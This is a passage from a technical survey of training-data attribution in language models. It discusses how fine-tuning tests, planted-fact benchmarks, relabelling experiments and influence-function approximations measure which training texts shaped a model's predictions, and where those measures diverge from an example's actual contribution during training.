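Nobody knows which web passages taught a model a given fact, so Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, created a test with a known answer. They found facts that a language model could not produce and fine-tuned it on texts stating them. If the model could then produce a fact, the texts stating it were presumably the source, and a good attribution method should rank them first.

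One version of the test, FTRACE-TREX, uses real facts from T-REx. The model, mT5, had already trained on Wikipedia, so it may have partly known some of them already. It could also infer a fact from a related one. For instance, it could infer that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii from a text that says he was born in Honolulu. To rule out both possibilities, Akyürek and colleagues built FTRACE-SYNTH, which has 5,000 invented entities linked at random. Their names vary to make keyword matching harder, so "entity-4" also appears as "IV-entity". The model answered none of the queries about these entities correctly before fine-tuning and 81 per cent afterwards.

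Akyürek and colleagues scored each method by the reciprocal of the rank of the first correct text, averaged over queries, so a perfect score is 1. On the real facts, BM25 scored 0.78 and the best single attribution method 0.64. On the invented facts, TracIn scored 1.00 and BM25 0.88. Each method ranked only a small set of candidates that always included every correct text, so the scores are upper limits. Even so, gradients can identify a planted source when the model has no other way to get the answer.

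With real facts, the model can also learn from texts that don't state the fact, which casts doubt on using the texts that do as the answer key. In *TRAK*, Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) tested an attribution method of the same name, which approximates influence functions with compressed gradients. On FTRACE-TREX, it scored 0.42 against BM25's 0.77. They then deleted the texts that each method had chosen for 50 queries and fine-tuned again. Accuracy fell by 10 per cent without BM25's choices, by 34 per cent without TRAK's, and by only 12 per cent without the texts marked as stating the facts.

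Park and colleagues suggest that the model may combine facts, for example that the largest pyramid is in Giza and that Giza is in Egypt. It may also copy a pattern, learning from "A person from Bulgaria is Bulgarian" that a person from Korea is Korean. They conclude that finding a text that supports an output is a different task from finding the text that caused it.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the deletion experiment in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* and also measured the effect on other facts. Models fine-tuned on all the data answered 86 per cent of 50 planted facts correctly. Deleting all 11,522 training examples that stated those facts lowered accuracy by 9 percentage points. The researchers also used a modified version of EK-FAC, the influence-function approximation that Grosse and colleagues applied to language models, to choose the same number of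 examples. Deleting these lowered accuracy by 46 points, although they included only 28 per cent of the examples that stated the facts.

Deleting the EK-FAC examples also lowered accuracy by 14 points on other facts with the same relations, while accuracy on facts with different relations changed by at most 4 points. Deleting the examples that state the facts lowered accuracy on other facts with the same relations by 1 point. This is better evidence for general associations than reading individual passages. The model seems to learn from the influential examples how to answer a type of question, as well as particular facts. A benchmark that accepts only texts stating the fact as correct would therefore penalise a method for finding many of the influential examples.

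### Controlled benchmarks

Jiao addressed this problem in DATE-LM by changing answers in the training data. For each of 20 selected answers, Jiao gave half the examples with that answer the same wrong one, for instance Canada instead of Italy. The queries were held-out prompts to which the fine-tuned model consistently gave the altered answer. A training example stating that the cheese caciocavallo was created in Canada can therefore count as a source for the claim that the Italian businessman Pietro Ferrero died in Canada. The example doesn't mention Ferrero, so the answer key is based on what Jiao taught the model rather than on what the text states.

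The change reversed the ranking of the methods. With Pythia-1B, a small open model, normalised gradient similarity found 49 per cent of the correct examples in its top 50 and BM25 found 31 per cent. On facts from FTRACE, gradient similarity found 23 per cent and BM25 found 78 per cent.

Jiao also deleted the top ten examples for each altered answer and retrained. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the retrained model still gave the altered answer for 27 per cent of queries when the deleted examples were ranked by BM25, and for 1 per cent when they were ranked by normalised gradient similarity. With Pythia-1B the gap was much smaller, at 18 and 13 per cent. The results include no random deletion, so they are more useful for comparing methods than for judging how much any one deletion achieved.

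Yu and colleagues' benchmark, CATT, varies one property of the training data at a time. In one task, documents teach a model with 4 billion parameters that an invented function, such as f2, always returns an invented value, v2. The query uses wording that appears in none of these documents. TRAK found about 90 per cent of the correct documents when each function had one document, but less than 10 per cent when each had fifty. EK-FAC fell from 70 to 45 per cent. BM25 did well throughout because each function has a unique name. Web text often repeats facts, so TRAK and EK-FAC may also do worse on real corpora.

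Yu and colleagues trace much of the problem to saturation in individual tokens. For a token that the model predicts with probability $p$,

$$\nabla L = (1-p)\,\nabla L_{\text{odds}}$$

where $L$ is the usual loss and $L_{\text{odds}}$ is the negative logarithm of the odds, $p/(1-p)$. A token with a probability of 0.99 gets a weight of 0.01, while one with a probability of 0.50 gets a weight of 0.50. After fine-tuning, the model may be almost certain of the very tokens that state the fact, so less relevant tokens dominate the document's score. Yu and colleagues removed the factor $1-p$ and averaged only the ten highest token scores in each document. The share of correct documents found by the plain gradient product rose from 7 to 100 per cent in the function task. On FTRACE-TREX, removing the factor raised the accuracy lost by deleting TRAK's choices from 8 to 40 points.

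This improvement suggests a problem with fine-tuning tests. Yu and colleagues predicted the effects of deletion better by leaving out the factor $1-p$, the model's remaining error on the token. An ordinary training step always includes this factor, which helps determine how far a fine-tuning step moves the model. A tail-patch may therefore give low scores to the texts that taught the model a fact, though Yu and colleagues did not test this directly.

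CATT also includes distractors, short lines that copy the query's wording but say that a different function returns v2. TRAK's score fell to nearly zero when Yu and colleagues added them. Yu and colleagues count a retrieved distractor as an error, but training on one could make "v2" more likely after that wording, just as training on the page repeating "English" could make "English" more likely after questions about language. So even when a fact is invented, texts that don't state it may also raise the answer's probability.

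### How far planted facts resemble ordinary learning

Planted facts are most useful for exposing failures. If a method or a fine-tuning test misses a planted text that is the only source of a fact, we have little reason to trust it on web text. Success is less informative, because the features that let us reliably identify the source also make the learning unusual. Akyürek and colleagues linked their invented entities at random so that the model could not infer one fact from another. On C4, names, relations and common answers account for many of the strongest proponents, and random links remove most of that structure.

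These experiments also differ from pretraining in scale. The main CATT experiments plant 50 facts in at most a few thousand documents, and the fine-tuning adjusts only a small set of added parameters. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their models learn one task at a time and that every answer is a single token. Pretraining mixes a vast range of subjects, and a fact may appear once or a million times.

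Planted texts are also among the last things the model trains on. A model may learn a fact from the web early in pretraining, then train for many thousands of steps on other text that can reinforce the fact, overwrite it or teach the model other ways to reach the same answer. Akyürek and colleagues also tested facts that mT5 had learned during pretraining, and BM25 again did better than the attribution methods. But nobody had planted those facts, and the model could have learned them from web pages outside the answer key. It is therefore unclear how well an attribution method that finds recent sources would find old ones.

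## Reversing a wrong prediction in a few steps

A training step can make the right answer more probable while the model still gives the wrong one. Reversing the prediction is therefore a stricter test than shifting the probability, and it is usually what an engineer wants when a model makes a mistake.

### Distance from the decision boundary

A classifier with two labels changes its prediction when its logit crosses zero, the decision boundary. A probability of $p$ corresponds to a logit of $\ln(p/(1-p))$, so a prediction at 0.55 is 0.2 from the boundary, one at 0.90 is 2.2 away and one at 0.99 is 4.6 away. Lowering the logit by 1 reverses a prediction at 0.55, but only reduces one at 0.90 to 0.77 and one at 0.99 to 0.97.

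In the logistic model from the worked example, two steps on the opponent (0, 1) reversed a prediction that started at 0.690. If the first weight were 1.7 instead of 0.5, the prediction would start at 0.881 and the same opponent would need seven steps to reverse it. The boundary is 2.5 times as far away, but reaching it takes 3.5 times as many steps because each step is shorter than the last. The success rate for reversals therefore depends partly on how confident the model was in its mistakes, so two attribution methods can be compared fairly only on the same set of mistakes.

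Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, found a similar pattern when they deleted examples and retrained. They estimated the smallest set of training examples whose removal would reverse a given prediction by a simple text classifier. The set tended to be larger when the predicted probability was further from one half, but there were many exceptions, including confident predictions that depended on very few examples. In one case, the classifier wrongly marked a review as negative because of a single training example, a negative review that also mentioned sex and drugs. The number of examples that must be removed depends on how strongly each one affects the logit as well as on how far the logit is from the boundary.

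### The precursor: FastIF

In *FastIF*, Guo, Rajani and colleagues (2020) used influence scores to correct a model by further training. Their BERT classifier had learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another by training on MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. They tested it on HANS, sentence pairs designed to catch models that rely on shortcuts such as word overlap. They took a small batch of HANS examples with known answers, the "anchors", and computed which MultiNLI examples were helpful, meaning that extra weight on them should lower the loss on the anchors' correct labels. They then took gradient steps on the helpful examples and repeated the procedure several times.

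Fine-tuning on helpful examples raised accuracy on HANS by more than 5.8 per cent on average, about 2.5 per cent more than fine-tuning on the anchors. Random examples did less well and harmful examples lowered accuracy, so the scores indicated whether an example would help or hurt, as well as how relevant it was. On Amazon reviews, however, neither helpful examples nor anchors made much difference. Guo and colleagues suspect that the anchors did not represent the test data well.

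The HANS results also include a shift without a reversal. On the pairs designed around word overlap, the loss improved but accuracy did not. The correct labels became more probable, but not enough to become the model's predictions.

### Relabelled proponents and unaltered opponents

*FastIF* aimed to improve accuracy on a whole type of input, while *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues, 2023) tried to correct one wrong prediction at a time. It compared three ways of choosing 50 training examples.

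| Method | Examples | Label during fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Proponents-correction | Top 50 proponents of the wrong prediction | Changed to the query's correct label |
| Opponents-tuning | Top 50 opponents of the wrong prediction | Unchanged |
| Baseline | 50 random examples with the wrongly predicted label | Changed to the query's correct label |

If a classifier labels a negative film review "positive", proponents-correction takes the training reviews that most support that prediction, relabels them "negative" and fine-tunes on them. Opponents-tuning fine-tunes on the training reviews that most oppose the prediction, with their labels unchanged.

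Each step used the ordinary training loss plus a multiple of the loss on the selected examples. Schioppa and colleagues varied this multiple from zero to a value at which the selected examples made up slightly more than half of the batch. They stopped when the prediction became correct or after 50 steps. The success rate is the share of mistakes corrected within those 50 steps. They also measured retention, the share of predictions on 50 other test examples that stayed the same, because a correction is of little use if it changes many unrelated answers.

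They ran the experiment on BERT trained on SST-2 (film-review sentences with two labels) and on a ResNet, a convolutional image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes). On SST-2, fine-tuning on either relabelled proponents or unaltered opponents corrected far more mistakes than the baseline, and in fewer steps. On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning on opponents did not work, and fine-tuning on relabelled proponents raised the average success rate by only 2 per cent over the baseline and cut the number of steps by 6 per cent.

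The baseline is a good control for relabelled proponents, because both methods change labels in the same way and differ only in how they choose examples. It is a weaker control for opponents, because they keep their original labels while the baseline trains the model on mostly false labels, such as "negative" for a favourable review. Random examples that already have the correct label would show more clearly how much the choice of opponents matters.

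Retention is also a coarse measure with only 50 examples, since each changed prediction lowers it by 2 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, about five of the 50 images would belong to any given class, so a correction that taught the model to call every cat a dog could still leave about 90 per cent of predictions unchanged. Schioppa and colleagues acknowledge that they did not distinguish damage to similar examples from damage to unrelated ones.

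### Opponents when there are many classes

With two labels, evidence against one is evidence for the other. If $s$ is the logit and $p$ is the probability of the wrong label, the gradients of the two log-probabilities are

$$\nabla \ln p = (1-p)\,\nabla s \qquad\text{and}\qquad \nabla \ln(1-p) = -p\,\nabla s$$

They point in exactly opposite directions, so ranking training examples by how strongly they oppose the wrong label gives the same order as ranking them by how strongly they support the correct one.

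With more classes, each class has its own logit. For a wrong label $w$,

$$\nabla \ln p_w = \nabla s_w - \sum_k p_k\,\nabla s_k$$

where the sum runs over all the classes. An example can lower $p_w$ by raising the logit of any other class, whether or not that class is correct.

Suppose a model assigns a photograph of a dog a probability of 0.50 for "cat", 0.30 for "horse" and 0.20 for "dog". A training photograph of a horse is an opponent of "cat" if a fine-tuning step on it raises the logit for "horse". If that logit rises by 0.7 and the others stay the same, "cat" falls to 0.38, "horse" rises to 0.46 and "dog" falls to 0.15. The step has changed the prediction from "cat" to "horse", which is also wrong, and made the correct answer less likely.

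Schioppa and colleagues found that 54 per cent of the opponents they retrieved for CIFAR-10 had the correct label, well above the 11 per cent expected if opponents came evenly from the nine other classes. The ranking therefore favoured the correct class, but in a typical set of 50, about 23 examples supported some other class. Proponents-correction avoids this problem because every relabelled example has the correct label.

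It would also help to use a better query, one that ranks examples by their effect on the difference between the correct and wrong logits. This would select examples that favour the correct label over the wrong one. Guo and colleagues came close to this by measuring influence on the loss for the correct label. The choice of query matters even more for language models, because they choose among many thousands of tokens. For the prompt about Victoria Park, fine-tuning on an example that opposes "United Kingdom" might make "England" or "Canada" more likely, rather than "Australia".

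### What a successful correction proves

A relabelled proponent provides new supervision, because the researcher has changed the label and the model may never have been trained on that input with that label. If training on it corrects the prediction, the input is related closely enough to the query for the new label to carry over, but the correction does not show that the original label caused the mistake.

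The logistic model shows how much of the effect can come from the new label. The example (10, 0), with label 1, was saturated, so a step on it raised the query's probability by only 0.014. If we change its label to 0, the model's error on it rises from 0.007 to 0.993. A single step at the same learning rate then lowers the first weight from 0.5 to −9.4 and the query's probability from 0.690 to about 0.0001. This drop occurs even though the original label was not wrong, because relabelling gives an example with almost no gradient a very large one.

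The small gap on CIFAR-10 fits this explanation. Fine-tuning on random images relabelled with the correct class corrected almost as many mistakes as fine-tuning on the top proponents, so most of the success came from the new labels rather than the attribution scores. Similarly, when researchers rewrite the responses in a language model's training examples, most of the success may come from the new responses.

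Changing training labels can often reverse a prediction, even when the model is retrained from scratch. In *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction* (2023), Yang, Xu and Yu used influence functions to choose which labels to change in the training data of simple two-label classifiers. For many test examples, they needed to relabel less than 2 per cent of the training set. When they retrained on the changed labels, the prediction reversed for about 72 per cent of film reviews and 87 per cent of posts in a hate-speech dataset. Such high rates on ordinary test examples suggest that relabelling can reverse correct predictions as well as wrong ones, so a reversal is weak evidence that the original labels were wrong.

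The evidence is better when the labels are known to be wrong. Yang, Xu and Yu deliberately swapped 1,000 of the 9,632 labels in the hate-speech data, and the resulting classifier marked "We will never forget their heroism" as hateful. Restoring just one of the swapped labels and retraining corrected the prediction, which shows that the mistake depended on that wrong label.

Schioppa and colleagues ran a similar test without planting errors. In a noisy dataset of toxic and non-toxic comments, they found 14 misclassified test comments with a top proponent that they judged to be mislabelled. For example, the model marked "Agreed. This is dumb." as toxic, and its proponent was "Yeah i no it sucks.", also labelled toxic. Training on the proponent with a corrected label reversed the prediction in 3.0 steps on average, compared with 5.1 when they shuffled the proponents among the test comments.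 Retention was 98.1 per cent, compared with 96.3 per cent for the shuffled pairs.

The shuffled proponents were also mislabelled comments, so they make a stricter test of the pairing than random examples would. But the experiment used only 14 hand-picked pairs, and it shows just that fine-tuning on the right proponent corrects the mistake faster than fine-tuning on a shuffled one does. Testing whether the proponent's wrong label caused the mistake would require correcting the label and retraining the model.

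Fine-tuning on unaltered opponents avoids the problem of invented labels. If a few steps of this fine-tuning correct the prediction, the training data already contained examples that could teach the model the right answer. The correction directly supports the claim that these examples oppose the wrong prediction. It does not explain why the model was wrong, since the opponents may have had too little weight in training, or later examples may have overwritten their effect.

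### The parameter-divergence bound

Schioppa and colleagues limited the correction to a few steps because they expected influence scores to become unreliable over longer runs. The scores are based on the assumption that a small change in an example's weight changes the final parameters by a proportionally small amount. They argue that this assumption breaks down as training continues.

Consider two runs that start from the same parameters and use the same batches in the same order. The only difference is that one run gives an example extra weight $\varepsilon$. After $T$ steps of plain gradient descent, the distance between their parameters satisfies

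$$\lVert\theta_{\varepsilon,T}-\theta_{0,T}\rVert \;\le\; C\,\varepsilon\,S\left(1+e^{2AS}\right), \qquad S=\sum_{t<T}\eta_t$$

Here $\theta_{\varepsilon,T}$ and $\theta_{0,T}$ are the final parameters with and without the extra weight. $S$ is the sum of the learning rates over all steps. $C$ limits how much the extra weight can change the gradient at any step, and $A$ limits how quickly the loss and its gradient can change as the parameters move.

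The part $C\varepsilon S$ is the direct effect of the extra weight, which adds up step by step. The exponential accounts for feedback. Once the two runs have slightly different parameters, their gradients also differ slightly, even on identical batches, and this can push the parameters further apart. The bound grows in proportion to the example's weight but exponentially with the amount of training.

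Schioppa and colleagues measured the distance between runs, because an upper bound does not prove that they separate this fast. They continued training from a saved checkpoint with extra weight on 16 examples and compared the result with an ordinary continuation. The distance grew exponentially for both BERT and ResNet, quickly at first and then more slowly. BERT's fitted exponential rate in the slower phase was between 30 and 130 per unit of $S$. At BERT's original learning rate of 0.00001, 10,000 steps add up to $S=0.1$. If growth continued that long, the distance would increase by a factor of about 20 at a rate of 30 and more than 400,000 at a rate of 130.

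For any fixed number of steps, a small enough $\varepsilon$ would still keep the runs close together. But removing an example changes its weight by a fixed amount, so researchers cannot make $\varepsilon$ arbitrarily small.

The bound depends on $S$ rather than on the number of steps, so taking only a few steps does not by itself guarantee that the scores remain accurate. The correction experiments used a learning rate of 0.001, which is 100 times BERT's original rate, so 50 steps have the same $S$ as 5,000 steps of the original training. Many corrections needed far fewer than 50 steps, but the theory does not guarantee accurate scores over the whole range.

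### Influence scores that stop predicting

Schioppa and colleagues also tested directly how long influence scores remain accurate. They chose 32 training examples and 16 test examples and computed influence scores for all 512 pairs at a saved checkpoint. For each training example, they then continued training with slightly less weight on that example. After every step, they measured how much the loss on each test example differed from its loss when training continued normally, and they correlated the 512 differences with the 512 scores. They repeated the experiment with new examples 25 times for BERT and 9 times for ResNet.

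For BERT, the correlation was high after a few steps, then fell quickly and fluctuated around zero. Using three checkpoints instead of one to compute the scores did not help. For ResNet, the correlation for TracIn peaked at only 0.3 and fell more slowly. A vision transformer, a different kind of image classifier, reached a much higher peak on the same image task before its correlation also fell. So low early correlation is not typical of all image models, but the correlation declined in every model tested.

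Random differences cannot explain the decline, because both runs in each pair used the same batches and random settings. The optimiser does affect how fast the correlation declines. It lasted longer when BERT was fine-tuned with plain gradient descent instead of Adam.

The original scores become worse at predicting the changes in loss, but the name "fading influence" can be misleading because the changes themselves may remain large or even grow as the runs move apart. The experiment is therefore good evidence against using a single set of scores to predict the outcome of a long run, but it does not show that the training examples stopped mattering.

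### How far ahead scores can predict in language models

Better methods can keep scores accurate for longer. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) left an example out of one training step and repeated the rest of the run unchanged. They compared the resulting change in loss with scores computed by tracing the example's effect through every later step. Earlier methods of this kind assumed plain gradient descent, even when the model had been trained with AdamW, a common version of Adam. Deng and colleagues derived scores for AdamW.

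For GPT-2, a small language model, the correction raised the rank correlation with the true effects from 0.48 to 0.84 at the lowest learning rate. For Llama 3.2-1B, the correlation rose from 0.33 to 0.67. Earlier scores therefore did poorly in part because they used the wrong formula for the optimiser.

Even the corrected scores' accuracy fell at higher learning rates, to 0.73 for GPT-2 and 0.28 for Llama. In small image classifiers, Deng and colleagues also found that accuracy fell as more training followed the omitted example. When only a few steps remained, the scores ranked the examples within each batch almost perfectly at all three learning rates. These results agree with Schioppa and colleagues that learning rate and length of training matter, but they show that how soon predictions fail depends heavily on the method.

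Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, tested a method that calculates the first-order effect of each training example exactly, by differentiating through every training step. They trained small language models on web text and arithmetic, removed random sets of examples from short stretches of training, and retrained from the checkpoint at the start of each stretch. For a model with 152 million parameters, the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes in loss ranged from 0.86 to 0.99 across four 100-step stretches. On the same kind of test, the correlation for scores from the plain gradient product at one checkpoint was close to zero.

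The exact method failed over a full run of 30,518 steps. In a model with 86 million parameters, the quantity that carries the effect backwards through training grew by 0.4 to 0.5 per cent per step, enough to double it roughly every 150 steps, and 45 per cent of the final scores were too large for the computer to represent. When Lee and colleagues capped the growth, the scores became usable, but their correlation with retraining was only 0.17 to 0.22. Over a stretch of 400 steps, the correlation was −0.08, but the batch size also differed from that of the shorter stretches, so length may not be the only cause.

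### Forgetting an injected fact

An example's effect on a particular answer can also shrink after the model is trained on other data. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) measured this in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, using OLMo, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. They resumed its pretraining, inserted passages about invented subjects such as a government of Mars, and tracked the log-probability of phrases that completed the invented facts.

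The log-probability jumped after the model trained on a passage, peaked within a few dozen steps and then declined. The fraction of the gain that remained fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the model lost about as much of the gain between steps 100 and 1,000 as between steps 10 and 100.

Ten identical copies of a passage produced a larger gain than ten paraphrases, but the model forgot the fact faster, and the two gains were similar by step 2,000. Reducing the batch from 2,048 sequences to 128 increased the immediate gain but also sped up forgetting. A tail-patch uses a batch of one, so its effect might be especially short-lived, though Chang, Park and colleagues did not test batches that small.

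Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, measured forgetting with a more exact comparison. They repeated a training stage of OLMo 2 1B but replaced a small part of the data with new documents. The official run, whose data were otherwise identical, served as the control. For each inserted document, they also held out a similar one, which let them subtract any gain from learning about the subject in general. An inserted document kept 68 per cent of its peak gain after 1,000 to 2,000 further updates, 39 per cent after 4,000 to 6,000, and 19 per cent after 12,000 to 16,000.

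Peak gain predicted final gain poorly. Documents inserted in the first 4,000 updates had an average peak gain of 0.084 in log-probability per token and kept 21 per cent of it. Those inserted after update 20,000 peaked at only 0.022, because the learning rate had fallen, but kept 82 per cent. Both groups' final gain was about 0.018. A fine-tuning test measures something close to the peak, so it could rank the early documents far above the late ones even though their final effects were about the same.

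Forgetting is consistent with the divergence bound. Two runs' parameters can move further apart while the runs' predictions about one fact become more alike, because most of the parameter differences may have little to do with that fact.

A model can also stop giving an answer before it has lost most of the gain in probability from training. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters 20 invented facts, one after another. When they trained it on repeated statements of each fact, the final model answered every question about an earlier fact incorrectly in 54 cases. In these cases, a median of 69 per cent of the original gain in the statement's log-probability remained. Recording only whether the answers were right would make these facts look completely forgotten.

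The later training data largely determined whether the model could still use a fact. After training on ten further facts, the model correctly answered about 8 per cent of questions about the original fact if the later facts came as repeated statements, and 46 per cent if they came as varied examples. Whether the original fact had come as repeated statements or varied examples made no clear difference. A correction that works after a few steps may therefore last or disappear depending on the data used in later training. O'Neill and colleagues could detect which happened only by continuing to train the model.

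## Sensitivity of the finished model and contribution during training

To use a fine-tuning test as evidence for an attribution, a researcher has to accept three statements:

1. The test measures how a prediction changes when the finished model trains on an example.
2. An attribution estimates how much the example changed that prediction during the original training.
3. The example has the same effect at both times.

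Fine-tuning the finished model on a training example shows how the example affects that model. The test provides no evidence for the empirical assumption that the example had the same effect during the original training. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, call the first effect the model's sensitivity to the example and the second the example's contribution.

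Many uses of attribution do not require sensitivity and contribution to be equal. The two only need to put examples in the same order for ranking, or have the same sign for sorting examples into proponents and opponents, but even these weaker assumptions can fail.

### Where the two quantities differ

Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, give a formula for contribution that is easy to compare with a fine-tuning step. Suppose a run of $T$ steps used example $z$ at step $s$. Leave $z$ out of that step and repeat everything else exactly. With plain gradient descent, the query's final loss rises by about

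$$\eta_s\,\nabla L(q,\theta_T)^{\top}\left[\prod_{t=s+1}^{T-1}(I-\eta_t H_t)\right]\nabla L(z,\theta_s)$$

Here $H_t$ is the curvature of the loss on the batch at step $t$, and $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. One fine-tuning step on $z$ lowers the query's loss by about

$$\eta\,\nabla L(q,\theta_T)^{\top}\,\nabla L(z,\theta_T)$$

Both expressions contain the query's gradient in the finished model. Sensitivity also uses the training example's gradient in the finished model, while contribution uses its gradient at the step when the model was trained on it. Contribution also includes the bracket, which represents all the later training. Each factor shrinks the example's effect in directions where a later batch has high curvature, because training on that batch pulls the parameters back. The two quantities should be close for examples from the last few steps of a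 run, but there is much less reason to expect this for text from the beginning of pretraining.

The expression for sensitivity does not include $s$, so identical texts get identical scores wherever they appeared in training, even though their contributions can differ a lot. Wang, Song and colleagues estimated the influence of each batch on the final state of Pythia-410M, a small language model. Influence was very high briefly at the start, then low for a long stretch, and rose gradually towards the end. They checked this by choosing training data for its similarity to held-out text during only part of the run. Selecting data this way in the first 2,000 steps and after step 20,000 worked almost as well as selecting it throughout. Selecting it only in the opening period, less than 4 per cent of training, gave about half the improvement.

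They also used a training passage about a military video game as the query for GPT-2. After one pass through the data, a different passage, about the history of war, had the highest estimated contribution. The query passage itself ranked first only after the second and third passes. A fine-tuning test would probably have ranked it first every time, because to first order a training step on a text lowers that text's loss at least as much as any other step of the same length.

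### A fact learned from a thousand near-copies

Suppose 1,000 almost identical web pages give answer A to a question and 250 other pages give answer B. If a single logit controls the answer and training has converged, the model gives A a probability of 0.80. Retraining without one of the thousand pages would lower this to 0.79984, and retraining without all of them would lower it to zero. One fine-tuning step on one of the thousand pages, with a learning rate of 1, raises the logit by 0.2, the model's remaining error on that page, and so raises the probability of A to 0.83.

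The test gives the page a score of three percentage points, nearly 200 times its leave-one-out effect of 0.016 points. A smaller learning rate could make the two match, but then the scores of all 1,000 pages would add up to only 16 points, whereas removing them all has an effect of 80 points. If no page gave answer B, the model could fit the copies almost perfectly and every score would be close to zero, even though the pages together taught the model the answer. The test therefore tends to overestimate the effect of a single copy, and it can overestimate or underestimate the effect of the whole set.

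Leave-one-out retraining is not a good standard here either, because it removes only what is unique to an example, as *Integrated Influence* (2025) points out. *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (2026) proves that in an idealised dataset made up of groups of interchangeable examples, every example's leave-one-out effect is exactly zero if every group has at least two members. The Shapley value, which averages what an example adds across every order in which the data could arrive, instead divides each group's value equally among its members.

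*Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) measured how much a model's fit to a record depends on having trained on that record. The average effect was 1.410 for unique records and 0.495 for records with near-duplicates. Yet the records with near-duplicates could be easier to extract from the model. A model can therefore have learned content very well even if training on that one record had little effect.

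Wang, Song and colleagues found that a training example's influence falls most when later examples resemble it. They distinguish this from forgetting, since the model may still know the content. The earlier example matters less because the later ones would have taught the same thing.

### An example the model now fits completely

Suppose that only one training page gives the answer to a question. The model's probability for that answer was 0.10 before it trained on the page and is 0.95 after several passes. Retraining without the page would lower the probability by about 85 percentage points. But the model's error is now only 0.05, so a fine-tuning step on the page with a learning rate of 1 raises the probability by just 0.2 percentage points.

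Because of saturation, the test underestimates a page's contribution during training here, by enough to reverse a ranking. The page that is the only source of its answer scores 0.2 points, while one of a thousand interchangeable pages scores 3. Their leave-one-out effects are 85 points and 0.016 points, respectively.

Increasing the learning rate does not solve the problem, because it multiplies the effects of all the examples. Starting from a checkpoint saved before the model fitted the page might solve it, if the researcher has one. The result would then describe the earlier model's sensitivity and still leave out the effects of later training.

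### An early example that taught a prerequisite

Some examples matter because they let the model learn from others. Suppose a model's score for a query is the product of two parameters, $a$ and $b$, which both start at zero. The derivative of the score with respect to each parameter is the value of the other, so examples that train only the product can't move either parameter while both are zero. An early example that raises $a$ to 1 lets later examples raise $b$ to 1. In the finished model, another step on the early example might raise $a$ by only 0.01, and the score from 1 to 1.01, even though the score would have stayed at zero without that example.

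Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues found a similar dependence in models with 86 million parameters. They first trained the models on data without arithmetic, then on arithmetic for 800 steps. A model that had started with program code solved 130 of 200 held-out problems, compared with 26 for one that had started with web text. Attribution within the arithmetic phase predicted the results of retraining almost perfectly, but it covered only the data in that phase, so it could not measure the code's contribution. They did not fine-tune the finished model on code again. Doing so might have little effect on its arithmetic, in which case the test would underestimate how much the code had contributed.

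Fine-tuning can also give the wrong sign for an example's contribution during training. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, trained a small network to list the features of plants and animals. It learned to separate animals from plants first, and mammals from birds later. Extra weight on "dog" helped the network with "sparrow" in the early stage, because both are animals, but harmed it in the later stage. A fine-tuning test during the later stage could therefore label "dog" an opponent of predictions that "dog" had earlier helped the network learn.

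Lee, Smith and colleagues also retrained without "dog", measured the loss throughout training, and found the same reversal. Leave-one-out retraining can therefore also miss the early help if researchers measure the loss only at the end. When they removed examples for short periods, removal had the largest effect during the stage in which the examples' influence scores had peaked. To describe this kind of contribution, researchers have to report when an example mattered as well as how much.

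They found related changes in the Pythia language models, where the influence between opening and closing marks, such as brackets, changed sign early in training. In a small language model, giving repeated patterns extra weight sped up the learning of a pattern-copying mechanism, and the effect was much larger when the extra weight came as the mechanism began to form than when it came earlier.

An early example can also affect which data the model sees later. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) considers systems whose behaviour helps determine their future training data. Removing an example changes what such a system trains on afterwards, and a fine-tuning step on the finished model cannot reproduce that effect.

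### A text the model never trained on

Fine-tuning on an article published after training ended may raise an answer's probability as much as fine-tuning on a real source would, even though the article cannot have contributed to the model. The test therefore overestimates contribution during training, by as much as the whole measured effect.

When the training corpus is available, the easiest error to prevent is identifying a text the model never trained on as a source of its prediction, because the researcher can test only texts that the model trained on. Without the corpus, a high score is very weak evidence that the text was a source. Even if the text is in the corpus, the measured effect may not reflect what happened in training.

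Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) give a further reason for doubt in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*. They computed attribution scores using models that had not trained on the dataset in question, including untrained ones, and the scores were still informative about the effects of the training data. Because these models had never seen the examples, the scores cannot have come from anything the models had learned from them. Some of the information in attribution scores must therefore come from similarities between the examples and the query, as the network's architecture represents them. This is indirect evidence about fine-tuning tests, since they did not fine-tune on unseen texts and compare the effects.

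### Further training as a gold standard

Wei and colleagues offer the strongest defence of testing the finished model, which is to stop claiming that the test measures what examples contributed during training. Many people who study a model did not make it. They may have downloaded its parameters from a site such as Hugging Face, without the checkpoints or the means to repeat the training. Wei and colleagues argue that these people cannot "go back in time" to measure contribution, but can measure sensitivity. Measuring only sensitivity does not require the assumption of equal effects.

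They propose further training as the gold standard for sensitivity. Start from the finished model and continue training on the full dataset. Return to the finished model and do the same without one example, then compare the results. For example $i$, the score is

$$a_i=\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\left[g\big(q,\theta+\Delta\theta(D_{-i},\xi)\big)-g\big(q,\theta+\Delta\theta(D,\xi)\big)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ is the finished model's parameters, $D$ is the training set and $D_{-i}$ is the same set without example $i$. $\Delta\theta$ is the change in the parameters from further training, and $\xi$ is the randomness in that training, mainly the order of the data. The measured behaviour is $g$. If $g$ is the query's loss, a positive score means the loss ends up higher without the example, which makes the example a proponent.

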